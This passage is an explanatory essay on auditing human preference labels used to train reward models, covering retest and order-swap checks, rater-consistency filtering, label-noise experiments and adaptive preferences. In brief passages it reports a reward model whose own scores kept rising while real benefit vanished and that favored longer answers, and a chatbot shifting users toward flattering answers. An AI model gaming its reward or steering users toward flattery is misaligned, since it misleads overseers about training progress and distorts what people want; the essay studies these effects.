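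The developer should log the exact request wording and options the user saw before approving, how many requests she had already answered in that session, and whether she opened any further details. The log should distinguish a click on a specific request from a standing rule or a default setting, and record what the agent did afterward.

In the appointment example, the log would show whether the chatbot asked only "Cancel Tuesday's appointment?" or also explained that the doctor planned to check whether the infection had cleared. If it asked only the question, her click shows she approved the cancellation, but not that she was willing to miss the check.

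## Testing a collection of judgments against the conditions

Most preference datasets hold one label per comparison, so a considered choice looks the same as a random click. To tell them apart, developers need to have the same comparison judged again under conditions they choose, so they have to plan most tests before collecting any data.

For each failure, the table lists the sign it tends to leave, the test that finds it, and whether a developer can build the condition into data collection, check it afterward, both, or neither.

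| Condition | Trace when it fails | Test | Build in or check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure on the rater | Labels crowd onto the answer that seems safe, and almost nobody skips a pair | Assign raters at random to different payment rules and compare their labels | Both |
| No undue influence by the model being judged | People who talked with the model approve of answers that outsiders reject | Ask outsiders to judge the same answers | Both, in part |
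| Capacity | Mistakes on pairs with known answers, often more of them late in a session | Mix in pairs with known answers | Both |
| Adequate information | Labels change when people see the full record or learn the outcome | Give the missing facts to a random sample of raters | Both |
| A shared reading of the question | Groups that agree elsewhere split on one question | Differential item functioning, then interviews | Both |
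| The rater has a preference | Repeated answers match about half the time | Repeat some pairs | Check only |
| The preference doesn't depend on how the developer asks | Labels change with order or wording | Reverse the order, or use equivalent wordings | Check only |
| The preference didn't come from manipulation or deprivation | None in the person's own labels | None for an individual | Neither |

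A developer can choose capable raters, inform them and pay them fairly, but can't give them a preference they lack. The developer can only find out afterward whether the labels reflect real preferences, and only for groups of labels, because any single label could be a lucky guess.

### Five tests and their blind spots

The simplest test is to show a rater the same pair again without telling her. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items in between, and using a different session if possible, so that she doesn't answer from memory. Repeating a pair exposes guessing but not a consistent mistake, such as a false belief that answer A is medically correct.

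The result also depends on what counts as a match. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one rater unknowingly scored some items twice. The two scores were identical 54.2% of the time and within one point of each other 86.1% of the time, so the rater could look inconsistent by the first measure and consistent by the second.

A rater can be consistent and still disagree with other raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again much later in reversed order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but different people agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study also included pairs of identical responses. The same check would work for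 preferences, since a rater who calls one of two identical responses much better can't be responding to its content.

Swapping the positions of the two answers tests for order effects. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,649 American adults to ten dilemmas about how an AI should behave, each shown in both orders. In one dilemma, a user who has had a bad day asks for a resignation letter, and the AI can either write it or first go through the user's savings and job prospects. On average, people chose the same option in both orders 79.3% of the time.

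Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On average, the same person took 9 seconds longer on dilemmas where they switched than on those where they didn't, and the dilemmas with the most switching also took the longest. Mitic and colleagues conclude that people switched when they were nearly indifferent. However, everyone saw each dilemma only once in each order, so the 79.3% reflects both the effect of order and ordinary wavering. Separating the two requires repeating some dilemmas in the original order as well.

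Passing this test doesn't show that a person's choices are consistent with one another. The dilemmas set five values against one another, and 504 people each answered all ten the same way in both orders. Only 22.6% of them made choices that fit a single ranking of the five values, compared with the 11.7% expected from random choices. Failing to fit a single ranking isn't necessarily a fault, because someone can reasonably put honesty above autonomy in a dilemma about chemotherapy and below it in one about satire.

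Asking a question in equivalent wordings tests whether a label depends on phrasing, but somebody has to decide which wordings are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair. They reject pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", which adds a second standard. They also accept "harmful" with "dangerous", which is more doubtful. An insult can be harmful without being dangerous, so a rater who answers those two questions differently may just be reading carefully.

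Pairs with known answers show whether raters are paying attention and can recognize a mistake. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, used one such question to screen its labels. These pairs can't test taste, because questions of taste, such as which of two openings sounds kinder, have no correct answer. Raters who recognize the test pairs may also take more care over them than over the rest.

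None of these four tests detects a rater who consistently reads the question differently than the developer intended. To find such misreadings, psychologists look for differential item functioning, where people from different groups answer one question differently even though their other answers suggest similar views. Suppose a developer matches raters from two countries by their answers to 20 other questions. Among matched raters, 70% from one country and 40% from the other call answer B "respectful". The gap suggests that the word means different things to the two groups, although they might instead hold different values on this one point. Interviews can help the developer tell which explanation is right.

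*Rating the Raters* (2026) does this with Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models that estimate each rater's general severity. An added term shows whether a rater is harsher on a particular item than that general severity predicts. In a comparison of AI models and people rating hate speech, the AI models seemed to interpret the more severe items more literally than people did but apply the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. The method can still miss differences in interpretation. If one group reads "respectful" more strictly in every question, the statistical model will count the whole difference as severity, and no single item will stand out.

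### An audit of 10,000 comparisons

Ghafouri and colleagues give a budget for a small audit. Five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per judgment, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments and $250. Suppose the items are comparisons and the second label matches the first in 400 of the 500 repeats, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 3.5 percentage points.

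To turn agreement into an error rate, assume that each rater has a definite preference about every pair and records the wrong answer with probability e. Two labels match if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 - e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8

The solution below one half is e = 0.113, so about 11% of the labels are random errors. The margin of error on the agreement rate puts this share between about 9% and 14%. On these assumptions, a rater who prefers A is about eight times as likely to choose A as a rater who prefers B. Because of these errors, even a reward model that predicted every rater's preference correctly would match only about 89% of the labels.

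Now suppose the developer repeats another 500 pairs with the answers in reversed order, and agreement falls to 70%. This 10-point drop has a margin of error of about 5 points. Random errors affect both batches equally, so the change in order accounts for the drop.

The share of pairs that order decides is larger than 10%. On such a pair, the rater aims for a different answer the second time, so her two labels match only 20% of the time instead of 80%. If q is the share of pairs like this:

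0.8(1 - q) + 0.2q = 0.7

This gives q = 1/6, so order decides about 17% of the pairs. The calculation assumes that order either decides a pair completely or has no effect on it.

The audit's other assumptions matter as much. If raters remember their first answers, agreement will be too high and the audit will miss errors. If they sincerely change their minds between sessions, the audit will count the change as an error. The repeated pairs must also be a random sample, and errors must be independent and equally likely on every pair.

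Average agreement can be high even when one rater is unreliable. It would also be 80% if four of the five raters gave the same answer to a repeated item 87.5% of the time and the fifth clicked at random. With 100 repeats per rater, the developer could easily spot the fifth. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is rather few. If the developer required 14 matches out of 20, about 6% of random clickers would pass, and about 9% of raters whose true agreement rate is 80% would fail.

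The audit also cannot distinguish errors from missing preferences, which require different remedies. Raters who had firm views on 60% of the pairs and guessed on the other 40% would also agree with themselves 80% of the time.

### Why a reward model's accuracy hides bad labels

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. To test whether accuracy reveals bad labels, Wu reversed some labels at random among the about 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic's 2022 data, then trained reward models on the result. Wu left the test labels unchanged.

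With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. With 30% reversed, it lost 4.5. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved once 16% of the labels were false. For the larger model, the gap halved at 33%.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If a share P of people prefer A, and a share s of the labels are reversed at random, then:

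P(label A) = s + (1 - 2s)P

In the antibiotics case, 75% of raters pick A. Reversing 10% of the labels lowers that to 70% and the fitted score gap from 1.1 to 0.85. Reversing 23% halves the gap. A still has the higher score in both cases, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, because a developer can compensate by lowering the penalty β. Wu therefore ran another test in which the size of the gap made no difference. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the model trained on unaltered labels scored the selected answers. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were false, and vanished when half of them were. Even then, the scores that the model trained on half-false labels gave its own selections kept rising as it had more answers to choose from,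 so a developer watching those scores would have thought the training was working. This model also tended to score longer answers higher. Because the scoring model learned from the original labels, flaws included, the test measures departure from those labels and not from what people want.

Errors on close pairs did more damage. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when the same number of clear-cut pairs were reversed. This is worrying because Mitic and colleagues found that people waver most on close pairs. Real labels should do less harm, though, because a wavering rater gets a close pair wrong about half the time, while Wu reversed every one.

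Accuracy is even worse at revealing a bias that raters share. Wu added errors only to the training data, but a shared bias also affects the held-out labels. If all of a developer's raters favor friendly openings, a reward model that learns to favor them too will look more accurate.

Comparing random halves of the data has the same weakness. *LLMAdBench* used each half to estimate people's preferences about where to place advertisements, and the two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 in its two conditions. This is good evidence that more people of the same kind would give the same overall result. It is weak evidence about any single label, because random errors average out over many judgments and shared errors appear in both halves.

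### What changed when researchers removed inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the prompts. More consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was -0.65. If that is right, inconsistent labels make a model more permissive as well as adding noise.

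The measure of inconsistency is open to question, though. The researchers had no repeated prompts to compare, so they sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But a careful rater can have a ratio near 1. Suppose one rater gives 20 to mild requests and 80 to dangerous ones, both for prompts about child safety and for prompts about privacy. Her ratio is about 1, even if she would give exactly the same scores next week. Another rater gives 90 to every prompt about child safety and 40 to every prompt about privacy. Her ratio is 0, which looks perfectly consistent, although she ignores all differences within a theme. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) wrote the prompts in *PluriHarms*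 at 11 levels of harm, so a careful rater had real differences to notice.

Severe raters may also have had less room to vary their scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 for a rater who averages 50, but only 30 for one who averages 90. Dividing a variance by the rater's own overall variance corrects for this only if the top of the scale reduces both variances by the same proportion.

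A low ratio of within-theme variance to overall variance may not mean that a rater is consistent. Suppose two raters both give 20 to the tenth of prompts that are too harmless to belong to any theme. The severe rater scores the rest around 90, with a standard deviation of 10, and the lenient one scores them around 50, with a standard deviation of 30. If neither treats one theme as worse than another, the severe rater's ratio is about 0.19 and the lenient rater's is about 1. The harmless prompts increase the severe rater's overall variance without changing her variance within any theme. She looks five times as consistent, but nothing in the example makes her more likely to repeat a score. Some of the link between consistency and severity could therefore come from how the ratio is calculated. Asking both kinds of rater to score the same prompts again would show how much.

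The headline gap of 13.2 points is between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. In the detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of five raters. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of 150, so the headline figure of 18.6% may combine both comparisons.

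The verdicts on these prompts were also unusually easy to flip. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three levels of harm, where a small shift in the average can change the verdict. The result shows that the choice of raters can matter a great deal on borderline questions, but not how many labels would change in ordinary training data.

### Excluding, weighting or asking again

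A developer who finds inconsistent labels can drop them, give them less weight or ask again. The best choice depends on whether the raters are making errors or guessing. The table applies three policies to the audit above, in which 80% of repeated labels match. One column is for raters who have a preference about every pair and err 11.3% of the time. The other is for raters who have firm preferences on 60% of pairs and guess on the rest.

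| Policy | Judgments per pair | Pairs kept | Wrong labels, if raters make errors | Guessed labels, if raters guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1 | 100% | 11.3% | 40% |
| Ask twice and drop conflicts | 2 | 80% | 1.6% | 25% |
| Ask twice, and a third time after a conflict | 2.2 | 100% | 3.5% | 40% |

If raters are making errors, asking the same question a third time is easy and works well. If they are guessing, it only produces a majority of random answers. A developer who doesn't know which is happening could add a "no preference" button when he asks again. If the order of the options decides the answer, asking a third time is just as useless, because the result will depend on which order he uses.

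Giving less weight to labels from error-prone raters keeps more of the data than discarding those labels. If errors are independent, the ideal weight for a label is the logarithm of (1 - e)/e, where e is the rater's error rate. A label from a rater with an error rate of 11% would then count about 2.5 times as much as one from a rater with an error rate of 30%.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability without repeats. Their method estimates the true preference for each pair, scores each rater by how often she matches those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and continues until the results stop changing. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training. The adjustment is fairly gentle. With the method's scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous vote of five equally reliable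 raters gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. The method drops pairs it classifies as ties, and every remaining pair gets a weight of at least 0.5.

The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference behind it. Huang, Zong and colleagues describe this assumption as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but it still determines which raters count as reliable. Suppose four ordinary raters and a pharmacist judge a series of medical pairs like the antibiotics case, and the four keep choosing the reassuring answer while the pharmacist correctly chooses the other. The method will probably infer that the reassuring answers are the true preferences and give the pharmacist a low reliability score.

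### Whose judgments survive the filter

That example supports the broader objection that filtering raters for quality is a way of choosing whose views count. Coyne points out that agreement among raters is the wrong check when the raters represent a divided public. Li and colleagues likewise treat disagreement about harm as information to keep.

Comparing a rater with her own earlier answers is fairer than comparing her with other people, because a person can hold a minority view consistently. But it can still skew the evidence, because people switch more on some questions than on others. In the study by Mitic and colleagues, people changed their answers on 11.5% of the resignation dilemmas and on 26.7% of those that set honesty against equity. A developer who dropped every changed answer would lose the most evidence on the question people found hardest, and the remaining answers would make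 the public look more decided than it is.

In PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent raters would change the mix of opinions more than the mix of social groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, but the raters the filter would exclude were much more permissive. Survey researchers often correct for missing people by giving more weight to similar people who remain, but that doesn't work when the missing people differ mainly in the opinion the survey is supposed to measure.

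Dropping individual labels for a reason unrelated to their content, such as a failed comprehension question, is safer than dropping all of a rater's labels because the rater wavered. A developer should also report the result with and without the filter. If the majority changes, the question is close and the developer's own rule decided it. When raters represent the public, the developer should count those who waver as undecided, because citizens don't lose their vote for being unsure.

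### Do cleaner labels train better models?

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. The closest evidence comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets and trained a model on each cleaned version. The most dependable method had six existing reward models vote on every label and removed a pair if more than half disagreed with its label. On Anthropic's data, the model trained on the remaining pairs won or tied 70.5% of the time against a model trained on the full dataset.

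Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. The researchers examined 50 flagged pairs from one dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which a different label can't fix. For two methods that let the researchers choose how much to remove, removing around 20% to 30% worked best. But on one safety dataset, a stricter vote that removed only the pairs all six models rejected cut the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 3.3.

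These gains show that a smaller dataset can beat a larger one, but they don't show that valid human judgments train better models. Reward models chose which labels to remove, and AI models did nearly all of the scoring afterward, so a cleaned dataset could score higher simply by favoring the responses that AI judges tend to rate highly. A vote among reward models would also tend to remove a person's unusual but sincere preferences. Yeh and Li checked the AI judge against people on 50 examples and found high agreement, but they acknowledge that their results can't show how many of the removed labels were wrong.

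Huang, Zong and colleagues also report models that are better aligned than those produced by standard methods, but they base their reliability scores on agreement between raters and don't test whether each rater would give the same answer again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did retest its raters, then trained and tested its reward model only on pairs where people had called one answer much better. That left 291 of 673 preferences, and the model predicted 72.8% of them. Because the test pairs went through the same filter, this figure can't show that filtering helped.

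A developer could check directly whether the tests help by training one model on labels that passed them and another on an equal number drawn at random from the full set. People with time, relevant knowledge and the full record would then compare the two models' answers. These judges should not all have passed the consistency filter, because that would bias the comparison toward the filtered model.

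### Preferences that pass every test

Suppose a woman's doctors have been curt with her for 20 years, and she now likes any medical answer that is short and polite and doesn't expect reasons. She picks such answers today and next month, whichever answer she sees first and however the question is worded. She understands the facts, gets every question with a known answer right, and nobody is pressuring her. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to poor options.

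Manipulation can also have a lasting effect. Wu cites a choice blindness experiment in which people's altered preferences between faces carried over into later choices. In another, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. A developer who retested these people after the trick could find their answers consistent.

The patient's judgments are still valid evidence of her preference, because she would have chosen differently if her preference had been different. The problem is how she came to have that preference. Her labels alone can't reveal this, because a woman who had excellent doctors and simply likes brevity could produce the same labels.

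A developer can learn more by comparing groups. He could randomly assign 1,000 users to a new chatbot and 1,000 to the old one for a month, then ask everyone to judge the same set of answers, written by neither chatbot. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second favor flattering answers, the new chatbot has changed what people want. The experiment can't identify which users changed. It also can't show whether the change was bad, since a good teacher would also produce a difference. The method works for influences the developer controls, but not for ones he can't randomly assign, such as 20 years of seeing bad doctors.

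He could instead give the patient a few weeks of answers that include reasons. If she comes to prefer them, her earlier choice depended on never having had anything better. If she still prefers the short ones, the question stays open, because a few weeks may not be long enough to undo the effect of 20 years.

Throwing out her labels would be a mistake. Poor and badly treated people are the most likely to have adaptive preferences, and a developer who discounted their judgments for that reason would be overruling people who are already used to not being asked. He can respect her preference by giving her short answers, but he shouldn't treat her contentment as proof that patients are owed no explanation, because labels can't establish what patients are owed.
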